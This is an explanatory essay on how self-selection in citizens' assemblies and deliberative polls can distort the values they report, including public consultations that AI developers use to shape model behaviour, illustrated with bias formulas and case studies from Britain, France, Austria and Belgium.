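# Self-selection in citizens' assemblies and the values they report for AI systems

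## How minipublics are recruited and why AI developers consult them

A minipublic is a small group of citizens recruited to represent a whole population. Its members learn about an issue, discuss it with one another and report a judgement, usually to the public body that asked for it. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes assemblies of about 100 people who deliberate for about 20 days, and citizens' councils of 15 who meet for a day or two. Ireland has held minipublics on same-sex marriage and abortion, and France has held one on climate change. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made them a permanent part of city government.

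Organisers choose the members by lottery, a practice called sortition that goes back to ancient Athens. The case for a lottery is partly statistical. If everyone selected took part, a large enough panel would resemble the population in age and income, and also in traits that censuses don't record, such as opinions and temperament. But participation is voluntary, and most people who are invited decline.

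In recent years, AI companies have begun asking minipublics, or similar groups, how their systems should behave. Public bodies have also consulted such groups about their own use of AI. Twenty-nine residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends in the spring of 2026 writing proposals for the county government's use of AI, as the public radio station KNKX reported in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

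### The two-stage lottery

Selection usually takes place in two stages, which Baharav and Flanigan (2024) set out formally in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*. Organisers first invite a random sample of the population, called the recipients, and those who volunteer form the pool. The volunteers report traits such as age, sex and education, and an algorithm draws the panel from the pool at random, subject to quotas. A quota sets the minimum and maximum number of seats for people with a given trait. Organisers need quotas because some groups volunteer far more readily than others, and a simple lottery among the volunteers would reproduce that imbalance in the panel.

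Suppose the organisers of a citizens' assembly write to 10,000 randomly chosen adults in a city where half of adults are graduates. About 5,000 of the recipients are graduates, and 200 graduates and 100 non-graduates say yes. The acceptance rate, meaning the share of recipients who join the pool, is 3% overall, but graduates make up two thirds of the pool. Drawing 40 names from the pool at random would seat about 27 graduates. If the organisers instead fix 20 seats for each group, a graduate in the pool has a 1 in 10 chance of a seat, a non-graduate has a 1 in 5 chance, and the panel matches the city on education. However, the 20 graduates all come from the 200 who said yes, and the quota does not correct for any difference between those 200 and the roughly 4,800 graduates who did not.

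Organisers often send between 10,000 and 30,000 invitations, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, and they have to guess how many people will refuse. The organisers of a German assembly on democracy wanted 160 members and assumed a 3% response rate, so they planned for 5,333 addresses. Some municipalities never sent their data, so the organisers invited 4,362 people in 76 municipalities, according to Bürgerrat Demokratie's *How sortition works*.

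Who can be invited also depends on the list from which organisers draw names. The Nordic countries keep central population registers, from which organisers can draw individuals with equal probability. Britain and the United States have no such register, so organisers there write to households from postal lists. *City Sampling for Citizens’ Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2026) notes that these lists are incomplete and under-represent groups including rural, Hispanic and non-English-speaking households. In Germany, each of 10,755 municipalities keeps its own register, and organisers must petition them one by one. For a national assembly on nutrition, organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters, approach no more than 80 municipalities at once and give every resident the same chance of an invitation. Gölz and colleagues developed algorithms that meet all three conditions. Organisers had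 previously relaxed the first two.

Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the Snohomish County assembly, mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. It found the addresses by combining voter and tax records. It also delivered about 250 letters by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people who might have no permanent address, as its director explains in Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Members received $500 each, and the organisers provided childcare. These measures may have brought in people whom a letter alone would have missed, but the assembly had 29 members, fewer than the cross-section of 40 the organisers had hoped for.

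Computer scientists have studied the second draw extensively. An algorithm assigns a probability to each panel that meets every quota, and a volunteer's chance of a seat is the total probability of the panels that include them. When the pool is lopsided, these chances cannot all be equal, as the graduates in the example show, so the designer has to decide what "as equal as possible" means. One rule makes the lowest chance as high as possible, but a volunteer who guesses which traits are scarce can then guarantee themselves a seat by falsely claiming one. Another rule keeps the highest chance as low as possible, but often leaves many volunteers with no chance. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise, which in its simplest form minimises the ratio of the highest chance to the average plus the ratio of the average to the lowest. Organisers can also make the draw public by releasing an anonymised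 list of panels, usually 1,000, and picking one live. Volunteers can then work out their own chances by counting the panels they are on.

Selection algorithms provide fairness only among volunteers. Someone who would never accept an invitation has no chance of a seat, however good the algorithm. At best, people have an equal chance of being invited, which is less than DemocracyNext's claim that under sortition "everyone has an equal chance to represent and be represented in turn".

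### What members do and what they hand over

Members first hear from experts and interested parties and question them. They then discuss the issue in small groups and full sessions, usually with a neutral facilitator. In Snohomish County this took around 40 hours. Specialists in technology, law and government gave talks, and members reviewed a list of the AI tools the county already used. In one exercise they acted out an emergency call in which a person having a heart attack had to deal with an obtuse AI operator. They then pinned proposals to the classroom walls, and others added comments on sticky notes.

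Minipublics usually produce a list of recommendations with the level of support for each. Officials can often reject them, though some must give reasons. Organisers commonly require a large majority before a recommendation goes forward. Kyi and colleagues mention a threshold of 75%, and Snohomish County's organisers set theirs at 80%. Members there voted anonymously on their phones and passed 35 recommendations, which went to the county council.

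KNKX reported that one proposal, to use AI as a tool for employees and not as a replacement for whole departments, fell short with 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have passed it. On a panel that small, it can matter a good deal who accepted the invitation letter.

### Assemblies, deliberative polls and opt-in surveys

Organisers, journalists and companies use the word "representative" for quite different kinds of groups, including the assemblies drawn by lot described so far and deliberative polls. A deliberative poll counts as a minipublic, but its organisers run it as a survey experiment. James Fishkin of Stanford University devised the method in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers first survey a random sample of the population. They then invite the same people to a weekend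 of discussion, with balanced briefing papers, trained moderators and competing experts, and ask the original questions again at the end. The groups are larger than most assemblies, typically from about 200 people to more than 450.

A deliberative poll produces percentages from before and after deliberation, rather than a text written by its members, as an assembly does. In a 2011 poll in South Korea, for example, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab takes such changes to represent "the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the chance to become better informed.

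That inference requires the people who attend to be like those who stay away, or at least to change their minds in the same way. Organisers can partly check this by comparing the first-survey answers of people who attend with those of people who decline the discussion, but they have no answers from people who also refuse the survey. Some polls add a control group that does not deliberate. The Stanford lab compared its participants with control groups in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, an October 2025 poll of 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado.

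An opt-in panel is a standing list of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay. Surveying one involves no lottery from the population and usually no discussion. Pollsters find these people online, and Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes how some give bogus answers. A researcher can take a sample from the list with the right proportions of men and women, old and young. On paper this sample may look much like an assembly, or better than one if it has 1,000 respondents. But the researcher did not start from a random sample of the population, so there is no record of who declined and no acceptance rate to report.

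How much self-selection matters depends on how the sample is used. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases its finding on a 2021 comparison of three opt-in samples with three randomly recruited panels, covering 29,937 US adults in total. NORC (2025), an American survey research organisation, grants that samples without random selection often come close to national benchmarks, but finds them less stable for particular groups. It cites errors of up to 15 percentage points in some groups, with especially large biases for Hispanic adults, Black adults and adults under 30. An opt-in panel may still have one advantage over an assembly on AI, because its members signed up to answer surveys in general, while people who give up three weekends for the assembly have probably considered whether AI is worth that much of their time.

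### How public input reaches a model

A company that builds an AI system has to decide what the system should do when a request is contentious, ambiguous or risky, and several companies now write these decisions down. OpenAI's Model Spec contains a small set of hard rules that nobody outside the company can override and a larger set of defaults that apply unless a user or software developer asks for something else. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and evaluates them against it, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic calls its document a constitution. When it published a new version in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model, Claude, uses the text to generate training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses.

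Rankings can also come from people. In a common training method, people compare several answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. A public consultation can therefore change the text or supply the rankings. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people ranked four possible answers to each of a series of requests. Researchers looked for where these rankings departed from the Model Spec and proposed amendments to address some of the differences. The company's internal reviewers adopted some amendments and set others aside, so the public's role was advisory.

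OpenAI says it consults people because "no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave". It also argues that more capable models will still need this guidance, because a model may be able to solve a mathematical problem without detailed rules, but greater capability does not settle how to trade one value against another. In its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, an account of a deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India, Meta similarly says that some product decisions involve difficult tradeoffs and that it wants to know what people expect.

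These are the companies' own accounts of their motives, and the companies have an obvious interest in public trust. In Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*, Fishkin names such trust as a benefit of that poll. Not every consultation seeks out the general public. Anthropic reported feedback on its 2026 constitution from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, though according to Tech Policy Press it had also worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to have 1,000 people draft a constitution of their own.

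When a developer appeals to the public, the strength of that appeal depends on how the participants were recruited. One member of the Snohomish County assembly told KNKX that she wanted to take part because she was "very against AI". Another, a software engineer who used AI every day at work, hoped to help the county become more efficient with it. Both motives are legitimate, but they bear directly on the subject the panel had to judge. Researchers speak of self-selection bias when willingness to take part is related to what they want to measure, so that volunteers differ from the population on that point.

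A facilitator at the assembly argued that it was much more representative than traditional public engagement, which often over-represents older, retired homeowners. He is very likely right. But a claim about what the public values requires comparing the panel with the thousands of people who received a letter and did not reply. If most of those invited decline, whether the panel's values reflect the public's depends on why they decline, and on whether their reasons are related to what they think about AI.

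## When a low acceptance rate distorts a result

### Counting who said yes

An acceptance rate depends on whom the organiser counts as invited and what the organiser counts as a yes. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) defines it as the share of everyone contacted who joins the pool, but not all organisers use this definition.

In 2017, for example, academics ran the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit in Manchester. The organisers asked 5,000 people about taking part. Of these, 2,742 were interested in principle, and 1,155 joined the pool after hearing the dates and the payment. The acceptance rate is 55% if it counts everyone who was interested, or 23% if it counts only those who joined the pool. Involve's *Citizens' Assembly on Brexit*, a summary of the assembly's work, leads with the larger number and calls it impressive. *Reflections on the representativeness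 of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations*, an earlier essay by Spada and Peixoto, gives only the smaller one, which it calls the "conversion rate".

Even 23% overstates the acceptance rate. The 5,000 belonged to a polling company's online panel and had just completed a long survey, so the count leaves out people who ignored the survey or never signed up to the panel. Joining the pool also didn't commit anyone to attend. Of the 139 people the organisers tried to recruit from it, 51 came to the first weekend. If both stages count, the rate falls below 9%. Where organisers write to households, one letter may reach four adults, so the rate per letter can differ from the rate per person.

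The best available collection of acceptance rates is a database of minipublics kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. About half the entries have no acceptance rate. Among the 343 that do, Spada and Peixoto found a median of 4%. Nine in ten were below 11%, and only four were above 40%. The data seem to be of poor quality, since Spada and Peixoto had to exclude 26 cases with a reported rate of 0% and one with a rate of 367% before calculating these figures. Contributors may also have mixed the different kinds of yes that the Brexit assembly recorded. Still, the errors would have to be very large for the true median to be anywhere near a majority.

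The database gives little support to some advocates' expectation that acceptance rates will rise as minipublics become a familiar part of government. Belgium and Ireland have regularly used minipublics, but an assembly in Belgium had a rate of 3% and two in Ireland had 10% and 7.5%. An assembly in Georgia, which had almost no experience of minipublics, had a rate of 44%.

### From refusals to a wrong answer

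Self-selection bias depends on a link between willingness to join and the opinion being measured. If everyone were equally likely to accept, the 4% who joined would differ from the 96% who did not only by chance. The acceptance rate alone is therefore not enough to determine the error in a result. The statistician Jelke Bethlehem expressed self-selection bias as a formula in 1988, and Flygare and Hedlin explain the formula and test it on real surveys in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*.

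Each recipient has a participation probability, q, which is the chance that this person joins the pool. Let y be 1 for a person who holds a certain view and 0 for a person who does not, so that the average of y is the share who hold it. Adding up q over all recipients gives the expected number of volunteers, and adding up q × y gives the expected number of volunteers who hold the view. The share of the pool with the view is therefore close to mean(q × y) / mean(q). Subtracting the true share leaves the bias:

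bias ≈ mean(q × y) / mean(q) − mean(y) = Cov(q, y) / mean(q)

The covariance of q and y, Cov(q, y), is mean(q × y) − mean(q) × mean(y). It is positive when people who hold the view are more willing to join than people who do not, and negative when they are less willing. When willingness and opinion are unrelated, the covariance and the bias are both zero, no matter how many people refuse.

Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people and want to know how many of them think an AI system should refuse to give medical advice. Of the 4,000 with degrees, 60% hold this view, and of the 6,000 without, 40% do. Graduates are more willing to join than non-graduates, and within each group the people who hold the view are more willing than the rest.

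| Recipients | Number invited | Acceptance rate | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates who hold the view | 2,400 | 8% | 192 |
| Other graduates | 1,600 | 4% | 64 |
| Non-graduates who hold the view | 2,400 | 3% | 72 |
| Other non-graduates | 3,600 | 1% | 36 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 3.64% | 364 |

The view is supported by 4,800 of the 10,000 recipients (48%) and 264 of the 364 people in the pool (72.5%), a gap of 24.5 percentage points. Bethlehem's formula gives the same gap. The average of q is 0.0364, and the covariance between q and support for the view is 0.0264 − 0.0364 × 0.48 = 0.00893. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.245.

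A panel of 40 drawn at random from this pool would have about 29 supporters, while a representative panel would have 19. With one more supporter, a minority view would reach the 75% threshold that some assemblies set for a recommendation, before the panel had discussed anything. A quota on education would correct only a small part of this error.

For a yes-or-no view, the error depends only on the true share of supporters, p, and the ratio of supporters' acceptance rate to everyone else's, r. In the example, supporters accept at an average rate of 5.5% and everyone else at 1.9%, so r is 2.86. Supporters' share of the pool is pr / (pr + 1 − p), which does not include the overall acceptance rate.

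Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error in another form, which separates the effect of who joins from the effect of how many join. Meng replaces the probability q with what people actually did. R is 1 for each recipient who joined and 0 for each who did not, and f is the share who joined. The error is then exactly Cov(R, y) / f. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so:

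error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

In this equation ρ is the correlation between joining and holding the view, and σ is the standard deviation of y, which is largest when opinion is evenly split. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however people decide whether to join. In the example ρ is 0.095, the square-root term is 5.15 and σ is 0.50, which again gives an error of 0.245.

The correlation of 0.095 is nearly half the maximum possible in this example, though many researchers would dismiss it as negligible. It is low because about 95% of supporters and 98% of the rest turn the invitation down, so knowing a person's view hardly helps to predict whether they will accept. Meng also shows that the correlation has a ceiling, which drops as the acceptance rate approaches zero. In the example, even a pool made up entirely of supporters would produce a correlation of only 0.20.

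The correlation also depends on which population the calculation covers. If the 10,000 recipients were a random sample of a city of a million, the correlation between being in the pool and holding the view would be about 0.009 across the whole city, with the same error of 24.5 points. A small correlation therefore doesn't imply a small error, and interpreting it requires knowing what share of the population is in the pool.

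Organisers cannot work out ρ from the pool, because everyone in it has an R of 1 and there is nobody to compare them with. Meng could estimate the correlation for polls before the 2016 US presidential election because he could later compare them with the official results. For support for Donald Trump it was about −0.005, meaning that his supporters were very slightly less likely to report their preference. Meng calculated that, with a correlation of this size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those from a simple random sample of 400. Organisers of minipublics cannot make the same estimate, because no later vote reveals the public's considered view of AI.

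### Larger pools and higher rates

Sending more letters would not help the organisers in the example. Ten times as many would bring in 3,640 volunteers instead of 364, but 72.5% of them would still hold the view. The conventional margin of error would shrink from ±4.6 points to ±1.5, because it covers only chance variation in sampling. The organisers would become more confident in the same wrong number, an effect Meng warns about.

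Meng measures the loss by the size of the simple random sample, with no refusals, that would have the same typical error. This effective sample size is approximately f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ². For the pool of 364, it is about four people. Because the formula squares the correlation ρ, cutting ρ by 20% raises the effective sample size by more than half.

A larger panel would reduce random error but not the 24.5 points of bias. Spada and Peixoto calculate that chance alone can move the result of a 40-person panel by about 15 points in either direction. With 400 people, that would fall to about 5 points.

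A large sample makes selection bias negligible only when it includes nearly the whole population, and no minipublic comes close to that. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, explains that a sample of 99% of the population will have almost no error even if its selection was somewhat biased, but that this doesn't help when a sample is merely big. If 9,900 of the 10,000 recipients joined, the share of supporters in the pool would be within about half a point of the true share.

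Unlike inviting more people, persuading a larger proportion of recipients to accept can reduce the distortion, depending on who is persuaded. If every rate in the table were multiplied by five, 18% of recipients would join, but the pool would still be 72.5% supporters because they would still be 2.86 times as likely to accept as everyone else. If a payment instead won over an extra 5% of every group, only 8.6% of recipients would join, but the share of supporters would fall to 58%. A campaign that mostly attracted people who already cared about the subject could make the pool less representative while raising the acceptance rate that the organisers publish.

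A high acceptance rate limits how large the error can be. If 80% of the 10,000 joined, supporters could make up at most 60% of the pool, since there are only 4,800 of them. If 4% joined, the pool could consist entirely of supporters or contain none. The US National Academies make the same distinction for surveys, saying that falling response rates increase the potential for bias but do not necessarily make bias more of a problem.

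Spada and Peixoto take the high refusal rate in the OECD data as a sign that people who accept probably differ systematically from those who refuse. They may well be right, but the median acceptance rate could be 4% even if there were no such differences.

### What surveys show about response rates and bias

Survey researchers have debated for about two decades how often potential bias becomes actual bias. They have better evidence than the organisers of minipublics because they can sometimes look up the true answers of people who did not reply.

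In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled estimates of bias from many studies and concluded that the response rate was a poor predictor of it. They emphasised how much bias varied within a single survey, where the same respondents could give an accurate estimate on one question and a very inaccurate one on another. Bethlehem's formula would lead us to expect this. A survey has one response rate but a separate covariance for each question, so neither a survey nor an assembly has a single overall bias. A panel might reflect the public's views on privacy quite accurately and badly misrepresent its views on whether to use AI at all.

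Flygare and Hedlin ran two small surveys of their own, and the one with the lower response rate was more accurate. In the first, they posted a questionnaire to 500 residents of Solna, a municipality near Stockholm, and 41% of those they could reach replied. Tax records showed that the people who replied had an average income of about 383,000 kronor, against 352,000 for the whole sample, so an estimate based on the replies would have been about 9% too high. In the second, they emailed all 82 members of a university psychology department, and only 28% replied. Yet the average salary of those who replied was within 100 kronor of the average for those who did not. With only 23 respondents, this may be partly luck.

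In the same Solna survey, 97% of respondents who had been eligible to vote in the 2014 general election said they had voted, but turnout in Solna was 86%. Some may have misremembered or not wanted to admit that they hadn't voted. But people who vote may also be more likely to answer letters asking for their opinion of politicians, a possibility that should worry anyone who recruits for an assembly.

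How an invitation describes its subject can also affect the result. Flygare and Hedlin describe a 2006 experiment in which Groves and colleagues asked people about birdwatching, but told some that the survey was about birds and others that it was about the design of shopping malls. The response rate was about 14 points higher for the shopping mall version. Among people who received a $2 incentive, the share who reported watching birds was about 8 points higher when the survey was presented as being about birds, and the gap was wider among people who received no money. The groups were randomly assigned, so at most one of the shares can match the true share in the population. In earlier work, Groves and colleagues had found a bias of under 5 points in the share of people interested in a survey's topic, so the effect is not always large. Still, organizers of an assembly on AI can hardly avoid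 it by disguising the subject in the invitation.

Later studies have not settled how much the response rate matters. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalyzed Groves and Peytcheva's data and found that bias also varied substantially between surveys, which the original analysis had not stressed. They argue that raising response rates can reduce the average bias across a survey's questions, even if it does little for some of them. They consider response rates imperfect predictors of bias but "far from irrelevant". Carina Cornesse and Michael Bosnjak's 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers supported this view, finding that higher response rates were associated with less bias.

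Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, found that bias did not rise in 776 European surveys conducted between 1999 and 2020, even though response rates fell by 7 or 8 percentage points a decade. They tested for bias using two-person households made up of a married man and woman. Exactly half the people in these households are women, so if women are much more or less than half of a survey's respondents from them, the survey has probably missed more of one sex than of the other. In 20% to 25% of the surveys, depending on the project, the share of women differed from half by more than chance would normally allow, but lower response rates did not make the error larger.

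This is reassuring about sex, but less so about opinions. A husband and wife share a home and often much else, so which of them fills in the questionnaire is little evidence of whether people who distrust technology refuse more often than enthusiasts do. Jabkowski and colleagues also limit their conclusion to high-quality surveys like the ones they studied, where median response rates ranged from 47% to 60%, more than ten times the median acceptance rate in the OECD database.

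Jabkowski and colleagues calculate that when opinion is evenly split and only weakly correlated with nonresponse, a fall in the response rate from 56% to 43% would increase the bias from around 4 points to almost 6. At an acceptance rate of 4%, the same correlation of about 0.1 would produce a bias of 24 points. Correlations of this size are not unusual. Flygare and Hedlin cite a study of five large social surveys in which almost all the correlations between responding and people's other recorded characteristics were below 0.10. The exception was a correlation of about 0.50 for people who had made a negative comment to the interviewer during recruitment, such as saying they did not trust surveys.

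A correlation of 0.1 found in surveys may not hold for assemblies, because it implies a much larger relative difference in willingness when few people accept. When half of the people invited respond, a correlation of 0.1 means that 55% of supporters and 45% of opponents reply. At an acceptance rate of 4%, supporters have to be nearly three times as willing as opponents. Surveys with response rates of around 50% provide no direct evidence on whether differences that large occur, and they ask for much less of a person's time than an assembly does.

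## Who accepts the invitation

In January 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents to apply for the Good Council, an assembly that would decide how to give away €25 million of her inheritance. University graduates were about six times as likely to apply as people with only compulsory schooling.

Organisers usually know almost nothing about the people who ignore the invitation, so researchers compare the volunteers with a census or a large survey. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) compared 1,422 applications with Austrian population statistics. Graduates' share of the applicants was 2.27 times their share of the population, while the figure for people with only compulsory schooling was 0.38, a sixfold difference. Income made a smaller difference. The richest quarter of the population had 1.4 times its proportional share of applicants,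 and the poorest quarter had 0.6 times.

### Education, age and sex

In autumn 2023 Austria's federal government held one-day assemblies in all nine provinces to discuss the pandemic and how to prepare for future crises. The national statistics office sent the 14,999 invitations and already had data on each recipient's sex, age group and level of education, so researchers could directly compare the people who accepted with those who did not. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, found that the odds of accepting were about 2.4 times as high for people with the Matura, the school certificate needed for university, as for people without it. Men and women accepted at similar rates, as did the three age groups.

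Education was also linked to volunteering for Climate Assembly UK, Britain's national assembly on climate change. In November 2019 the organisers wrote to 30,000 households, sending a fifth of the letters to deprived areas because they expected fewer replies there. An average household had two eligible members, so the letters reached about 60,000 people, of whom 1,727 volunteered. That is an acceptance rate of 5.8% per letter, or 2.9% per person. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, compared 1,715 of the volunteers with respondents to a national survey, leaving out 12 whose gender the survey had no category for. Highly educated people were heavily over-represented in the pool, despite the extra letters to poorer areas. Older people, city dwellers and men were also more willing to join, as were people from ethnic minorities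 once the researchers allowed for other traits.

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which first met in October 2019, recruited by telephone. *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* (Fabre, Apouey and colleagues, 2021) reports that a polling company generated 300,000 numbers and contacted 96,500 that were in use. About 11,400 people picked up or answered a text message; 700 were ineligible, 6,600 declined and 4,100 expressed interest. The acceptance rate was therefore about 4% of the numbers contacted, or 38% of the eligible people who responded. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some of the 4,100 dropped out before the company had finished choosing members. It selected 191 people, including substitutes, and 159 came to the first session.

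People with fewer qualifications were especially likely to turn the French recruiters down. The company had a quota for education, but people without the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving certificate, made up 41% of the members at the first session, compared with 50% of the population. Organisers of a British climate jury had similar trouble, according to *Details of jury recruitment*, a supplement to a study of the jury. Nobody without qualifications responded, and very few respondents had only the most basic ones. The organisers tried to compensate by recruiting extra people from the next level up, but 47% of the jury still had qualifications at or above the level of the first years of university, compared with 34% of the country.

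Age and sex follow no such consistent pattern. Older people were over-represented in the British pool, but people over 60 supplied only 0.6 times their share of applicants to the Good Council, where people aged 30 to 44 were the most likely to apply. The Good Council also drew almost equal numbers of women and men. An organiser could reasonably expect too many graduates, but wouldn't know which age groups were missing until the replies arrived.

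### Political interest, trust and confidence

Earlier studies reviewed in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) found that people who join minipublics also tend to be more interested in politics than the public and more confident that they can influence it. But the demographic gaps between participants and the public are much smaller in minipublics than in more traditional forms of political activity. One forum in Louisiana attracted people who were more moderate than average and valued discussion highly.

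Members of the French convention filled in a questionnaire on their first day, and researchers put many of the same questions to two samples of about 1,000 French people in the spring and autumn of 2020. Members were more likely than the public to say that most people can be trusted. About 87% of members were also confident that randomly selected citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues, compared with about 30% of the public.

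Self-selection is an obvious explanation, since a person who thinks assemblies are pointless has little reason to spend weekends at one. But the members had already spent a day meeting one another and hearing from experts when they answered the questionnaire. Fabre and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the members more trusting, and that some wishful thinking may have played a part. A questionnaire completed before anyone arrived would have separated these explanations.

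Participants in the 2023 Austrian assemblies differed from the public in another trait that censuses do not record, which psychologists call "locus of control." This is how far people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Bechtold and colleagues asked participants about it at the start of each assembly and found that they had a stronger sense of control than a reference sample of about 2,000 Austrians who answered the same questions. The comparison is imperfect because the reference survey was designed for people aged 18 to 59, while the invitations went to people as old as 89. Still, the result fits Jacquet's review, and people who feel powerless are probably less eager to spend a Saturday advising the government.

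### Views on the topic itself

Of the 1,715 Climate Assembly UK volunteers whom Flanigan and colleagues studied, only 4 said they were "not at all concerned" about climate change. About 6% of people gave that answer in the national survey the researchers used for comparison, so a representative pool of the same size would have included about 100 such people.

If 6% of the 60,000 people reached were unconcerned, about one in 900 of them volunteered, compared with one in 33 of everyone else. The precise ratio is uncertain because the comparison survey dates from 2016, three years before the letters went out, and concern may have risen in the meantime. Some applicants may also have exaggerated their concern on a form for a climate assembly. But even with the organisers' own population benchmark of 5.1%, there would have been 87 unconcerned volunteers if concern made no difference to volunteering.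 On either figure, the rest of the population was more than 20 times as likely to volunteer.

Even so, the missing group was small. Leaving out every unconcerned person would reduce their share from 5% or 6% to zero, which would change few votes. The effect on the discussion could be greater, because members also question experts and draft proposals, and they may never hear an argument that nobody in the room believes.

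The organisers of Climate Assembly UK set a quota for climate concern, but they could only select from the pool they had. According to the assembly's published figures, 3 of the 110 people selected were "not at all concerned", about half the proportional number. The organisers made up for this by selecting 16 people who were "not very concerned", compared with a proportional number of about 10. Together, the two sceptical groups were slightly over-represented. The second group is a doubtful substitute for the first, because a person who is not very concerned about climate change may still accept that the government should do something about it.

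Flanigan and colleagues conclude that the organisers should have sent far more invitations. At the rate unconcerned people volunteered, the organisers would have needed to send about 45,000 letters to find six. To have the right number of unconcerned members, they would have had to seat all six, with no lottery among them. Those six would also have been unusual among unconcerned people, hardly any of whom are willing to attend an assembly on the subject.

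The smaller British jury had even fewer respondents to choose from who were unconcerned about climate change. According to *Details of jury recruitment*, none of the respondents was "not at all concerned". The organisers tried to recruit extra people who were "not very" concerned, but one of them dropped out before the start.

Views on the topic also affected who applied to the Good Council, though less strongly. The application form asked whether wealth in Austria was fairly distributed, and 191 of the 1,422 applicants (13%) thought it was. The share in the population was about 24%, based on Haselmayer's figures. People who considered the distribution unfair were therefore about twice as likely to apply. This ratio is modest, but it produced a gap of 11 percentage points because both groups are large. Even the near-total absence of unconcerned people from the British pool could not have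 caused a gap that large. Engelhorn is a well-known campaigner for wealth taxes, and some recipients may have taken the invitation as a request to join her side.

The French convention is the most encouraging case, partly because its organisers set no quota for views on climate change, so any match between the members' opinions and the public's would not have come from a quota. They decided against one because they had no population figures for such views as reliable as a census.

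Fabre and colleagues found no major difference between assembly members and the public on how severe climate change would be or what it would do to France. The two groups also gave similar answers about the need to change lifestyles, the importance of their own standard of living, their satisfaction with life, and whether they faced difficulties that the authorities failed to see.

Members differed from the public on other questions. They were a little more likely to blame human activity for climate change, more likely to want France to act ahead of other countries, and much more likely to see lobbying as an obstacle. They were more supportive of a range of climate policies, though both groups ranked the policies in a similar order. They cared more about protecting the environment, and they put more weight on imagination and independence in bringing up children and less on obedience. But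 they were slightly less keen on taking from the rich to give to the poor, so they were not simply more left-wing.

Fabre and colleagues judge the convention broadly representative, which seems fair on most of what they measured, but weaknesses in their comparison could have hidden a larger gap. They surveyed the public at least six months after the members, with a pandemic in between. They also used quotas to draw their public samples from people willing to answer a questionnaire, so those samples may be missing some of the same kinds of people as the convention. The researchers point out that only 16% of the people who started their survey dropped out, whereas most of the people who responded to the convention's recruiters declined. This is somewhat reassuring, but the dropout rate doesn't account for people who never started the survey.

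The British figures describe the pool of volunteers, while the French figures describe the convention's members, whom recruiters had already balanced on six traits, including education and region. Nobody appears to have measured the climate views of all 4,100 people who expressed interest in the French convention, so the two countries' volunteers cannot be compared directly. It is therefore unclear whether the French result was better because recruiters could talk to hesitant people by telephone instead of sending letters.

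### Why people refuse

A gap between volunteers and the public shows that some people are missing, but not why they stayed away. Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had turned down one of three Belgian minipublics. The G1000 was a one-day national event in 2011, organised by citizens during a long political crisis. The G100 was a weekend meeting about the future of a small municipality. The Climate Citizens Parliament met for three weekends in 2015 at the invitation of a provincial government. All three covered costs and arranged childcare, but none paid its participants. About 3% of the people invited to each one accepted.

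The interviews lasted from 45 minutes to two hours, and Jacquet sorted the reasons people gave into six kinds. Many people gave more than one.

| Reason for refusing | What people said | How often it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Private life comes first | Free time belongs to family, or work is a duty that outranks politics | Often |
| Conflict of schedule | A wedding, a class, a shift or a relative in hospital fell on the same day | Often |
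| No impact | The event would not influence anyone with power | Often |
| Lack of political confidence | Politics is for people who understand it | Less often |
| Dislike of public meetings | Groups are unpleasant, and others may judge what one says | Less often |
| Political alienation | Politicians do not listen, and consultation is a form of manipulation | Less often |

Of the reasons for declining, a scheduling conflict seems the least likely to distort a panel's values, because weddings and hospital visits happen to people of every opinion. Some interviewees were disappointed to miss the event. Others admitted that the conflict was a convenient excuse, so a few of these refusals may have had another reason.

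Alienation is at the other extreme. Someone who believes politicians consult the public only to manipulate it probably has distinctive views about regulation, expertise and public institutions. If such people stay away, an assembly loses the most distrustful part of the population, and its members may be too ready to believe that officials or companies can oversee a new technology. Other people refuse because they expect the event to have no impact, which is a milder form of the same problem. They wanted some sign that the message would reach anyone outside the room, though they did not demand that the results be binding.

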